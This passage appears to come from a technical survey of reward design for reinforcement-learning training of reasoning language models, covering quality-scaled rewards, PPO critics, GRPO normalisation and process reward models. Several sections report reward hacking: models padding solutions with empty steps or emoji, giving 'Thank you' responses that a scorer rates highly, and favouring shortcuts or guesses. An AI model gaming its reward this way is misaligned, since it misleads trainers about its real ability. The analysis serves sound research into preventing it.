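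*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* also adds the accuracy and reasoning rewards, with equal weights. In its chess experiments, the model earns credit for true claims about a position even if it then chooses a bad move. The accuracy reward there is a small network's estimate of the chance of winning after the move, rather than a 1 or 0, so a good second-best move earns nearly as much as the best.

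To shift weight towards the types of claim on which the model is doing worst, *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* keeps a running average $\mu_k$ of the model's recent scores on each type $k$ and sets

$$w_k = \frac{\exp\bigl((1-\mu_k)/T\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl((1-\mu_j)/T\bigr)},$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the weights favour weak areas. A minimum weight then ensures that the model doesn't neglect what it has already learned.

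The weights are adapted because some claims are much easier than others. Whether a move gives check follows directly from the rules, and the model learned this within about 50 steps. Predicting how strong players would continue requires a search many moves deep. With fixed weights, the model earns the easy rewards and then makes little progress on the rest. With adaptive weights, the weight on checks fell from 0.14 to 0.05 within 20 steps, and the weight on predicted continuations reached 0.24 by step 300. Adaptive weights reduced the average error in estimated winning chances from 22.0 to 18.7 percentage points for a model that had first imitated a million worked examples. The benefit was modest for a model that had imitated only 10,000.

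Training on this sum did not lower the model's accuracy. Qwen3-8B found the best move 53.6% of the time, compared with 53.4% after training on accuracy alone from the same starting point. But the result depends on the claims being checkable. When scores from GPT-4o-mini replaced the checks, the model drifted towards informal thinking aloud, and two other judges rated its reasoning lower on every criterion.

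### A bonus that only right answers can earn

In programming, a model can pass tests or fail them regardless of how well it explains its plan. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, therefore pay for reasoning only when the program passes every test. Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, their formula is

$$R = o + o \times q.$$

The scorer is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of reasoning texts. To make the pairs, another model wrote a plan for a program, then wrote better versions of it, for example by removing redundant steps, and worse versions, for example by introducing factual errors.

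Fan and colleagues compared this strict formula with two looser ones over 500 training steps. The first added the quality score regardless of the test results. Within 50 steps the score was close to its maximum of 1.0, but the model's programming had stopped improving. The second multiplied the quality score by the share of tests passed, so a program that failed one test in ten could still receive 90% of the bonus. It also did worse than the strict formula, under which the quality score and programming performance both rose gradually.

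Quality scores from failed programs were evidently easy to exploit. The scorer was also weak. On the team's own benchmark, it chose the better of two reasoning texts in only 62.6% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%. It was still useful when its scores were strictly conditioned on correctness. The trained model averaged 57.4% on several programming benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for outcome-only training. In mathematics, the same method raised the average from 48.0% to 51.5%.

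These figures count right answers, so they are weak evidence about shortcuts. The scorer's benchmark is also inconclusive, because each pair in it contrasts sound reasoning behind a working program with flawed reasoning behind a broken one. The bonus goes only to working programs, where the scorer has to tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning that happened to succeed. Fan and colleagues assume that working code almost always comes from sound reasoning. If so, the problem that a quality-scaled reward is meant to solve would be rare.

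The size of the bonus matters too. With $w = 1$, as in their formula, the table's shortcut still wins by 1.17 to 1.14. The weight needed to favour care is

$$w > \frac{p_s - p_c}{p_c q_c - p_s q_s},$$

provided that the bottom of the fraction is positive. If it isn't, the ordinary product would favour the shortcut as well, and no weight will help. The two formulas are closely related. Dividing the bonus formula by $1 + w$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 without changing which behaviour is best:

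$$\frac{o(1+wq)}{1+w}.$$

A right answer with a quality score of 0 then earns $1/(1+w)$ of the maximum reward, or half of it at $w = 1$. The weight $w$ therefore sets what share of the maximum reward a right answer earns when its reasoning is worthless.

A threshold gives such an answer no reward, which makes it the strictest of these rules and the most abrupt. A small scoring error near the threshold can decide whether an answer gets the full reward or none, and above the threshold, better reasoning adds no reward. Scores also vary between rollouts, and if the table's shortcut passed the threshold more than two-thirds of the time, it would again earn more reward on average than the careful derivation. Some trainers apply a threshold by discarding low-scoring rollouts instead of giving them a reward of 0.

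### SCOPE-RL and bounded multiplication

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, multiply several measures of quality together. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, splits each right solution into steps and labels every step as useful, mechanical (routine calculation), redundant, a needless retreat from correct work, or an error. The reward is

$$R = o \times S_u \times \prod_k (1 - \lambda_k r_k) \times \frac{1}{1 + 0.5\ln(N+1)},$$

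where $S_u$ is the share of useful steps, $r_k$ is the share of each other kind, and $N$ is the number of steps. The penalty weights $\lambda_k$ are 0.05 for mechanical steps, 0.20 for redundant ones, 0.25 for retreats and 0.40 for errors.

Liu and colleagues decided against adding the marks because a high mark for brevity could make up for poor reasoning. They also decided against simply multiplying the marks because a single bad category could reduce the whole reward to zero. In their version, every penalty weight is below 1, so each penalty factor stays above zero.

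That choice means an error lowers the reward very little. A ten-step solution with six useful steps and four mechanical ones earns 0.267. If one of the mechanical steps becomes an error, the solution still earns 0.258, even though the error may invalidate the argument. A two-step solution with one useful step and one error also earns 0.258, because the length factor offsets the larger share of errors. The formula mostly rewards short solutions with a high share of useful steps, and it is not well suited to catching a right answer that rests on one decisive mistake.

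Expert opinion fits this reading. Three mathematicians compared 200 pairs of correct solutions. In each pair, one solution came from the model trained with SCOPE-RL and the other from a model trained on outcomes alone. The mathematicians preferred the SCOPE-RL solution for its conciseness in 72% of pairs and for its logical coherence in 59.5%. Logical coherence had the smallest margin of the five qualities they judged.

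Rewarding brevity can also encourage guessing. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an early attempt to combine a score for shorter responses with the accuracy reward. The model began to leave its reasoning section empty and guess. SCOPE-RL guards against this by multiplying the length factor by the share of useful steps, but a one-step guess would still score highly if the judge labelled that step useful.

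A reward given only for right answers also does not help the model learn from problems it cannot solve. Liu and colleagues therefore train in two stages and use the product above only in the second. In the first stage, the trainer breaks each hard problem into a chain of smaller questions with checkable answers. An answer in the chain earns credit only if all the earlier ones are right, and the final answer earns credit only if the whole chain is right, so a lucky final answer after a wrong start earns nothing. This is a kind of quality score that needs no judge during training.

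With the strict order, Qwen3-8B averaged 65.9% on four mathematics and science benchmarks after this stage, compared with 60.2% when each smaller answer earned credit independently and 57.6% when only the final answer earned credit. Outcome-only training on the original problems reached 55.8%. The second stage raised accuracy slightly, to 66.4%, but shortened responses by 16% and raised the share of useful steps from 60.7% to 64.5%. With a different set of training problems, the second stage added 2.4 points of accuracy. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from checking intermediate results, not from the judge's labels.

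### Rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Trainers have long added extra rewards to speed up learning, and some kinds cannot change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this for *potential-based shaping* in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The method assigns a number, called a potential, to every state. Here the states are partial solutions, and the potential $\Phi$ could be an estimate of their quality. Each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns an extra

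$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Language-model training usually sets $\gamma$ to 1. The extra rewards then cancel in sequence, leaving the final potential minus the initial one. If the potential of every finished solution is 0, the total is $-\Phi(\text{start})$ for any rollout on the same problem.

Suppose the initial potential is 0.5. The careful derivation raises it to 0.9, which adds 0.4 to the reward, and finishing subtracts 0.9. The shortcut lowers it to 0.3, which subtracts 0.2, and finishing subtracts another 0.3. Both lose 0.5 in total, so the average rewards become 0.1 for the derivation and 0.4 for the shortcut, as far apart as before.

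Shaping of this kind can help a model find sound reasoning sooner when such reasoning already succeeds most often, but it cannot make the model give up a more reliable shortcut. The gains in confidence that Yoon and colleagues measure have a similar form. However, their total includes the model's final confidence, which is not subtracted at the end, so rewarding these gains does change the incentive.

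Scaling by quality also changes which behaviour is best, as it must to favour careful work over the shortcut in the table. This makes scoring errors serious, because an error in $q$ can change what the model is being trained to do, whereas an error in a potential may slow training but leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

### The cost to sound reasoning that scores badly

A scorer may underrate a valid solution that uses an unfamiliar method or leaves out steps any expert would skip. Suppose a terse but sound method succeeds 80% of the time but gets a quality score of only 0.5. Multiplying correctness by quality gives it an average reward of 0.40, compared with 0.54 for the longer derivation, which succeeds 60% of the time and scores 0.9. Training would then replace the terse method with the longer one, lowering accuracy by 20 percentage points without making the reasoning any sounder. With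 a quality threshold above 0.5, the terse method would get no reward.

The bonus for right answers is gentler. It favours the terse method when $w$ is below about 1.43, and the careful derivation over the original shortcut when $w$ is above about 1.11, so a weight of 1.25 would get both cases right. But this range is narrow and changes with every success rate and score, and a trainer doesn't know in advance which low-scoring solutions are shortcuts and which are merely terse.

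SCOPE-RL shows a possible sign of this cost. Before its second stage, the model solved 14 of the 15 problems on one 2025 AIME exam at least once in 128 attempts, and afterwards it solved 12. It lost one problem on the other 2025 exam and none on the 2024 problems. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to the model concentrating on cleaner, shorter derivations at the expense of variety. Three problems are too few to confirm a real decline, but the loss is a reason to keep the earlier version of the model for uses where one success in many attempts is enough.

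## Scaled rewards in PPO with a learned critic

The formulas compared so far determine which behaviour earns the highest average reward. PPO uses each response's advantage, measured against the critic's prediction, to update the model. Flawed answers that receive the same reward can therefore have a negative advantage on one problem and a positive one on another, because the critic's predictions differ between problems.

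### From the final reward to each token

PPO usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, tested on simulated walking robots. Let $s_t$ be the problem plus everything the model has written before token $t$, $V(s_t)$ the critic's prediction at that point, and $r_t$ the reward for token $t$. Each token has a prediction error,

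$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is positive if the prospects look better after the token than before it. The advantage adds up this error and all the later ones, giving less weight to those further away:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Here $T$ is the last token, and the discount parameters $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both lie between 0 and 1. The parameter $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate stops at the critic's next prediction, and at $\lambda = 1$ it uses the actual rewards.

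Suppose that only the last token earns a reward, $R$, and that both parameters are 1. Every prediction after the first then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving

$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(s_t).$$

When $R$ is a scaled reward, the critic has to predict the quality of the reasoning as well as the chance of a right answer.

### Easy and hard problems

Suppose a right answer with sound reasoning earns 0.95, a right answer with flawed reasoning earns 0.3, and a wrong answer earns 0. The table uses the critic's prediction at the start of the response.

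| Response | Reward | Advantage if the critic expects 0.6 | Advantage if the critic expects 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.75 |
| Flawed, right answer | 0.3 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −0.60 | −0.20 |

Scaling the reward therefore suppresses flawed successes on easy problems but still reinforces them on hard ones, where models take the most shortcuts.

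The reinforcement may be temporary. If the model starts to find sound solutions to the hard problem, the average reward rises, and once it passes 0.3 the flawed answer's advantage turns negative. If the model never finds one, the average can't pass 0.3. A flawed method that is right 80% of the time earns 0.24 on average, so each of its successes still has an advantage of +0.06 even when the model uses no other method.

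A good critic can also locate the flaw. Suppose, for simplicity, that the flawed step is one token and that the critic predicts 0.6 until the model writes it and 0.3 from then on. With $\lambda = 1$, the flawed token and everything before it get an advantage of −0.30, and everything after it gets 0. Setting $\lambda = 0.95$ concentrates training on the mistake, because the flawed token still gets −0.30 but a token 20 places earlier gets only −0.11 and one 100 places earlier gets almost nothing.

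Real critics may not detect mistakes this well. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) examined a run that trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, and estimated the true chance of success at points within a response by having the model finish it several times from each point. It reports that this chance often changed sharply while the critic's predictions stayed almost flat. A critic that predicted 0.6 throughout would give every token of the flawed answer −0.30 at $\lambda = 1$, including the tokens in its valid steps. At $\lambda = 0.95$, only the last few dozen tokens would get a noticeable share, wherever the mistake was. A quality-scaled reward probably makes accurate prediction harder, because the critic must also detect flaws that don't affect the answer.

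### Scaling the reward or scaling the advantage

A trainer could instead leave the reward alone and multiply the advantage by a weight after subtracting the baseline. *Self-Credit* (2026), a method for agents that work over many turns, does this with a different weight for each turn. With a quality score as the weight, the two options are

$$\underbrace{oq - V}_{\text{scaled reward}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{q\,(o - b)}_{\text{scaled advantage}},$$

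where $b$ is the critic's prediction of the plain outcome reward. They look similar, but the second trains the model to maximise the average of $q(o-b)$, with $b$ held at its current value. A right answer gets $q(1-b)$ and a wrong one gets $-qb$.

| Response, with $b = 0.6$ | $q$ | Scaled advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 0.95 | +0.38 |
| Flawed, right answer | 0.3 | +0.12 |
| Careful, wrong answer | 0.9 | −0.54 |
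| Careless, wrong answer | 0.2 | −0.12 |

Training pushes the careful failure down more than four times as hard as the careless one, and a flawed right answer never gets a negative advantage. The same problem arises when wrong answers get −1 before scaling, because the scaled advantage is half the reward $(2o-1)q$ when $b$ is 0.5.

Scaling the advantage instead of the reward can reverse the direction of training. If the model uses the careful derivation (right 60% of the time, quality score 0.9) half the time and the shortcut (right 90% of the time, score 0.3) the other half, $b$ is 0.75. Scaling the advantage gives the derivation an average advantage of −0.135 and the shortcut +0.045. Scaling the reward gives the derivation +0.135 and the shortcut −0.135.

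Better-separated scores wouldn't help. The baseline always lies between the two success rates, so the less reliable method has a negative average whatever its score, as long as its successes and failures score the same. If the scorer lowered the scores of failed derivations because of their mistakes, training would favour the derivation only when those failures scored below 0.3.

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows more generally that adjusting advantages can amount to maximising a different reward. Its results cover adjustments that depend on how often the model solves a problem, such as giving hard problems more weight. The formulas don't apply directly to a quality score, which differs between responses to the same problem. But a trainer who reweights advantages should still work out which reward the new weights imply.

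One way to protect careful failures is to apply the weights only to successes. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) does this for coding agents, reducing the advantages of passing attempts according to their quality. With this reduction alone, attempts rapidly grew longer, output became increasingly random and test results were unstable, possibly because the reduction weakened the push towards successes but not the push away from failures. The method therefore scales all the passing advantages back up to their original total. If two passing attempts each start at +0.4 and have quality factors of 1 and 0.5, they end at about +0.53 and +0.27. The poorer attempt still gets a positive advantage, so this method, too, can only slow the growth of flawed successes relative to sound ones.

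### Normalisation, the KL penalty and clipping

Many trainers also normalise advantages across the whole batch, subtracting the batch mean $\mu$ and dividing by the batch standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{A}' = \frac{\hat{A} - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Normalising advantages across the batch cancels the overall scale of the scores. If a new scorer halves every mark and the critic has learned to expect half as much, the advantages and their standard deviation both halve, so the normalised values stay the same. Normalisation also preserves the relative sizes of the rewards, so it can't correct a scorer whose marks are too close together to favour careful work. *SeeUPO* (2026) argues more generally that the best policy stays the same because the same two constants apply to every sample. Normalising within each problem's group lacks this guarantee because the constants differ between problems.

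Normalisation doesn't always preserve the balance between the reward and the *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually its starting point. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In their PPO experiments, Xi and colleagues subtracted $\beta$ times this divergence from the reward, with $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.3 depending on the task. Before rescaling, a reward of $R$ usually multiplies a response's starting probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.3$, that factor is 28 for a reward of 1 but only 5.3 for a reward of 0.5. If a scorer usually gives good work 0.5 instead of 1, the effect is therefore much the same as doubling the penalty.

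When the penalty is part of the reward, as in those experiments, dividing by the batch standard deviation rescales the score and the penalty together, so their balance doesn't change. When the penalty is a separate term in the training objective, normalisation restores the scale of the reward alone, so a uniform cut in the scores has little effect. Some trainers drop the penalty altogether. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, did so because a model can't exploit a rule-based reward the way it can a learned one, a reason that would no longer hold with a learned quality scorer.

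PPO's clip offers less protection against extreme scores than its name suggests. For one token, the objective in the PPO paper by Schulman and colleagues is

$$\min\bigl(\rho\hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\bigr),$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one and $\epsilon$ sets the limit. The clip applies to $\rho$ and leaves $\hat{A}$ alone. At the first update on a batch, $\rho$ is 1 and the clip has no effect, so an advantage of 7 pulls 20 times as hard as one of 0.35.

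If the only reward is a final one between 0 and 1, and the critic's predictions stay in the same range, the raw advantage at $\lambda = 1$ stays between −1 and +1. Unbounded weights are riskier. Mei and colleagues avoid multiplying rewards by their exponential weight partly because they expect the variance to be too high.

### When the critic is wrong or out of date

A badly initialised critic can ruin a training run even with a plain outcome reward. Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO and initialised the critic as a copy of a reward model, as is common. A reward model learns to judge complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The critic's predictions therefore rose as a response went on, which made early tokens look better than they were. The model learned to write much shorter responses and scored 5.6% on AIME.

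Yuan and colleagues pretrained the critic on responses from a fixed policy and used $\lambda = 1$ for its training targets, while keeping a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. The critic needs the higher value because the final reward's direct contribution to an earlier token's target is multiplied by $\lambda$ for each token in between. At $\lambda = 0.95$, less than 1% is left after 100 tokens. With both changes, the score reached 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. *VAPO* (2025) later adopted both techniques.

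The policy did best with $\lambda = 0.99$. Setting $\lambda$ to 1, which makes the advantage the reward minus the critic's prediction, lowered the score to 29.4%, probably because the advantages became too noisy. A trainer who scales rewards by quality should also pretrain the critic on scaled rewards, because a critic that has learned only the success rate will at first predict rewards that are too high.

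The same error appears whenever the scorer becomes stricter during training. Suppose the average reward on a problem falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the critic still predicts 0.6. A response worth 0.5 is now better than average, but it gets an advantage of −0.10 instead of +0.10. At $\lambda = 1$, this error adds noise but leaves the average update correct. Schulman and colleagues show in their work on GAE that this holds however inaccurate the critic is.

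When $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's error can bias training towards a particular length. If every prediction is 0.2 too high, the differences between successive predictions are still right, and the whole error enters at the last token. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the last token's advantage is 0.20 too low, while that of a token 20 places earlier is only 0.07 too low. This penalises ending the response more than continuing it, so responses get longer until the critic's predictions adjust. A scorer that becomes more lenient has the opposite effect. Subtracting the batch mean removes only the part of the error that all tokens share.

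A trainer can limit the damage by rescoring stored responses with the new scorer and retraining the critic before updating the policy again. Even with a fixed scorer, the critic has to keep adjusting because the expected reward changes whenever the policy does. *TPPO* (2026) is designed to help the critic track these changes, but it assumes a final reward with only two possible values and leaves other rewards to future work.

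### Scores for every step

A trainer who uses a process reward model (PRM) can pay each step's score as soon as the step ends, instead of combining the scores into one final reward. The usual formula then adds them up. From step $k$ of $n$, with $\gamma = 1$, the reward still to come is

$$G_k = r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_n.$$

If the scores lie between 0 and 1, an extra step can raise this total but never lower it. A ten-step solution that scores 0.9 on every step earns 9. Adding twenty trivial steps with the same score raises the total to 27, while the right answer earns only 1. The critic's baseline doesn't remove this incentive to add steps.

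Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on the outcome reward plus scores from a PRM. The model learned to write long strings of empty steps, some just a single word or an emoji, and its total reward on one number-sequence question reached 146.42. Accuracy on the MATH test set was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training on the outcome reward alone. With the PRM scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first pass through the data and later fell further.

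Dividing the scores by the number of steps, or charging a fixed amount per step, didn't reliably solve the problem. When Gao and colleagues padded solutions artificially, both rules could still prefer the padded version. They proposed two other remedies. Clipping (unrelated to PPO's clip) subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and caps the result at zero:

$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\, 0).$$

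Good steps then get zero reward and bad ones get a negative reward, so padding can't increase the total. Differencing gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last gets only the outcome reward. The later scores cancel, so the rewards from any step except the last onward sum to that step's own score plus the outcome reward, however many steps follow.

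With both remedies, accuracy reached 31.4%, less than one point above training on outcomes alone. The differences were similarly small on larger models, and on Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct accuracy was slightly lower with the step scores (76.0% against 76.4%). The remedies stopped the collapse, but these results give little reason to add the step scores.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, change how the scores combine. People who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often rank each solution by its worst step, and the method, called PURE, trains for the same quantity. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the reward still to come is

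$$G_k = \begin{cases} \min(r_k, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } k \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } k > w. \end{cases}$$

PURE gives the worst step's score to that step and to each step before it, and later steps get zero. Its scorer can give wrong steps negative scores. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7, the first three each get −0.5 and the fourth gets 0.

| Step | Score | Reward still to come, sum | Reward still to come, minimum |
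|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Under the sum, even the wrong step has a positive total, because a good step follows it. Under the minimum, a single error decides the value of the solution, which suits right answers that rest on one decisive mistake. Trainers can keep their existing code, which adds rewards up, by first replacing each score with

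$$r_i^* = \frac{\exp(-r_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/\tau)}\; r_i.$$

At a low temperature $\tau$ (0.1 in the experiments), nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the new values sum to something close to that score.

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With the sum, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. In one example, the sum rewarded the opening steps, which only planned the solution, and penalised the steps that attempted it, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

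| Reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average on all five benchmarks | Average without AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| Step scores only, minimum | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| Step scores, plus outcomes on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | 46.0% |

Almost all of the combined reward's five-point lead over the outcome reward alone comes from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. The other two models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points over all five benchmarks, and their gains were more even. All the scores are inflated because they come from the best saved version of each model, and they measure only whether answers are right, not whether the reasoning is sound. The combined reward adds the step scores to the outcome reward, so these runs did not test multiplying the two.

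The main runs had no critic and computed the baseline from other responses to the same problem. When Cheng and colleagues tried GAE with a critic, the results were similar. The model improved a little more slowly and training was slightly steadier towards the end, but each update took about 30% longer.

Using the minimum delayed the model's exploitation of the scorer but did not prevent it. When trained on step scores alone, the model began giving empty or irrelevant responses, such as "Thank you", at training step 270, and the PRM scored them highly. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this. However, a run on Qwen2.5-7B with doubled step scores still collapsed within five updates, after the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive responses as correct. The team made only one update per batch, so PPO's clip could not slow the collapse.

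Using the minimum step score also gives a model an incentive to leave out steps or merge several into one, whereas the sum encourages it to add steps. This is because each extra step is another chance for the PRM to give a valid step a low score. If the PRM does this to 2% of valid steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error is about 10% in a sound five-step solution and 45% in a sound 30-step solution.

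## Scaled rewards when advantages are computed within a group

For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, GRPO's advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The group mean takes the place of PPO's critic. Dividing by the standard deviation causes new trouble for a quality-scaled reward, because it removes the scale that the quality score was meant to add.

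Suppose a group of four has one right answer with sound reasoning and a reward of 1, one right answer with flawed reasoning and a reward of 0.5, and two wrong answers with rewards of 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.415, so the advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. Training still reinforces the flawed answer, but only a fifth as strongly as the sound one. If the model later gets all four right, with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, the sound answers get advantages of +0.58 each and the flawed one gets −1.73.

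With the product $o \times q$, a right answer gets a negative advantage only if

$$q_i < \frac{m}{G}\,\bar{q},$$

where $m$ is the number of right answers in the group and $\bar{q}$ is their average score. When a quarter of the rollouts are right, a flawed answer must score less than a quarter of that average before training discourages it. As with PPO, scaling suppresses flawed successes on easy problems and reinforces most of them on hard ones. *GDEPO* (2026) derives a condition of the same kind for rewards that combine correctness with other criteria. If the other criterion is layout, a negative advantage on a right answer is a nuisance, but for a flawed-but-correct solution it is the whole aim.

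### Small differences become full-size updates

If the four right answers had scored 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89, the last would still get an advantage of −1.73. Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying every reward by a positive constant, leaves the advantages unchanged, so a gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 0.5. Few judges can reliably tell 0.89 from 0.90. An exact tie gives every rollout an advantage of zero.

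Outcome rewards don't have this problem because their standard deviation can't get very small. In a group of eight, it is 0.33 with one right answer and 0.5 with four. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which concerns recommendation systems, calculates that dividing by the standard deviation of such rewards stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant. The paper's own rewards could also be fractions, because they were the share of people who had named a recommended item. An item named by one person out of 40 could then get the same advantage as an item named by all 40. In one run, the model drifted drastically from its starting point after about 850 steps. A different model, trained with a control on length, did not, so the amplification is a worst case.

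*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains what happens to a scorer's noise. Write each reward as $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. Then

$$\sigma^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2.$$

If all the rollouts are equally good, $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ is zero and the advantages are entirely noise, with a typical size of 1. Halving the noise wouldn't shrink these updates, because the standard deviation would halve too. The same work found that not dividing by the standard deviation improved training when rewards were dense and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

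Noise can also reverse an update. The reasoning in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) implies that the chance of a rollout getting the correct sign depends on how far its true reward lies from the group mean, compared with the judge's random error. If that error is as large as the true spread, a rollout one standard deviation above the mean of its group of eight gets a negative advantage about 14% of the time. Most rollouts lie closer to the mean, so their signs are reversed more often. Leaving out the division doesn't prevent these reversals, but it keeps the reversed updates small when the scores are close together.

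A coarse scale reduces the noise by producing more exact ties, but it loses information. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge who gives every solution in a group the same score adds nothing to the ranking, since the scaled reward is then the outcome reward times a constant. It also claims that nearly constant scores have nearly the same effect, which is true when the group contains both right and wrong answers. But when every answer is right, scores that differ by a hundredth still produce full-size updates.

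The simplest remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The answer with 0.89 then gets an advantage of −0.0075. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that subtracting the group mean is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to comparing each rollout with the average of the others. It concludes that only the treatment of the standard deviation changes what the model is optimising. A trainer can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which one odd group can hardly affect. Neither remedy is always better than dividing within each group, which helped a 2-billion-parameter model in the recommendation experiments.

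### How the division can favour a shortcut

The division can even change which behaviour training favours. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when training teaches a model to bluff instead of admitting that it doesn't know. It notes that with standardising, training no longer switches from favouring one behaviour to favouring the other at the point where their expected rewards are equal.

Suppose a careful derivation is right 40% of the time with a quality score of 0.9, and a shortcut is right 90% of the time with a score of 0.3. Multiplying correctness by quality gives average rewards of 0.36 for the derivation and 0.27 for the shortcut, so training should favour the derivation. In a group of two, however, GRPO gives +1 to the higher reward and −1 to the lower, however large the gap between them. If the group has one rollout of each kind, the derivation gets the higher reward 40% of the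 time. The shortcut gets it whenever it is right and the derivation is wrong, which is 54% of the time, so training favours the shortcut.

Larger groups weaken this effect because their means and standard deviations vary less. If the model uses each method half the time, the derivation's average advantage is −0.07 in groups of two, −0.05 in groups of four and +0.04 in groups of eight. Groups often contain eight or sixteen rollouts, so the problem should mostly arise when the two methods' average rewards are close.

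### A lone right answer

With a plain outcome reward, GRPO's advantages depend only on the number of right answers $n^+$ and wrong answers $n^-$ in the group:

$$\hat{A}^+ = \sqrt{\frac{n^-}{n^+}}, \qquad \hat{A}^- = -\sqrt{\frac{n^+}{n^-}}.$$

In a group of 16 with eight right answers, each right answer gets an advantage of +1. If only one is right, it gets $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87. The larger advantage is useful if the model reached the answer through sound reasoning it rarely produces, but a lucky guess gets the same advantage. Wang and colleagues call the part that comes from guessing the *spurious advantage*.

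A model that can reason through 10% of its attempts at a four-option question, and guesses on the rest, reaches only 31% of its right answers by reasoning, according to the split between reasoned and guessed successes described earlier. On average, about 1.19 of a weight of 3.87 would go to reasoning and 2.68 to guessing.

Multiple-choice questions don't often produce the most extreme weights. A model that only guesses among four options gets exactly one of 16 rollouts right in about 5% of groups. More often about four are right, and each correct rollout gets a weight of around 1.73. Whole-number answers from −10 to 10 are more of a problem, because random guessing gets exactly one right in 37% of groups.

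Scaling by quality does surprisingly little about this. If the lone right answer has a quality score of $q$ and the other rewards are 0, the mean is $q/G$ and the standard deviation is $q\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The advantage is therefore

$$\frac{q - q/G}{q\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}.$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the quality score. A guess with a score of 0.1 gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as a complete derivation with a score of 1. Only a score of 0 prevents this, because the guess then gets the same reward as the wrong answers. Without the division, the guess would get 0.094 and the derivation 0.94.

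SignBalance, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, changes the weights without using a quality score:

$$\hat{A}^+ = c, \qquad \hat{A}^- = -c\,\frac{n^+}{n^-}.$$

They set $c$ to 1, so a lone right answer among 16 gets +1 instead of +3.87. The second formula makes the advantages in a group add up to zero, so each of the 15 wrong answers gets −0.067.

SignBalance's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by $\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$, so it gives less weight to hard problems and more to easy ones. It can't distinguish a guess from a derivation, so it cuts the reward for a rare sound solution as much as for a lucky one. The size of the update is independent of the mix of right and wrong answers only for the right ones, though Wang and colleagues describe it as independent without that restriction. If 15 of 16 rollouts are right, the wrong one gets an advantage of −15, compared with −3.87 under GRPO.

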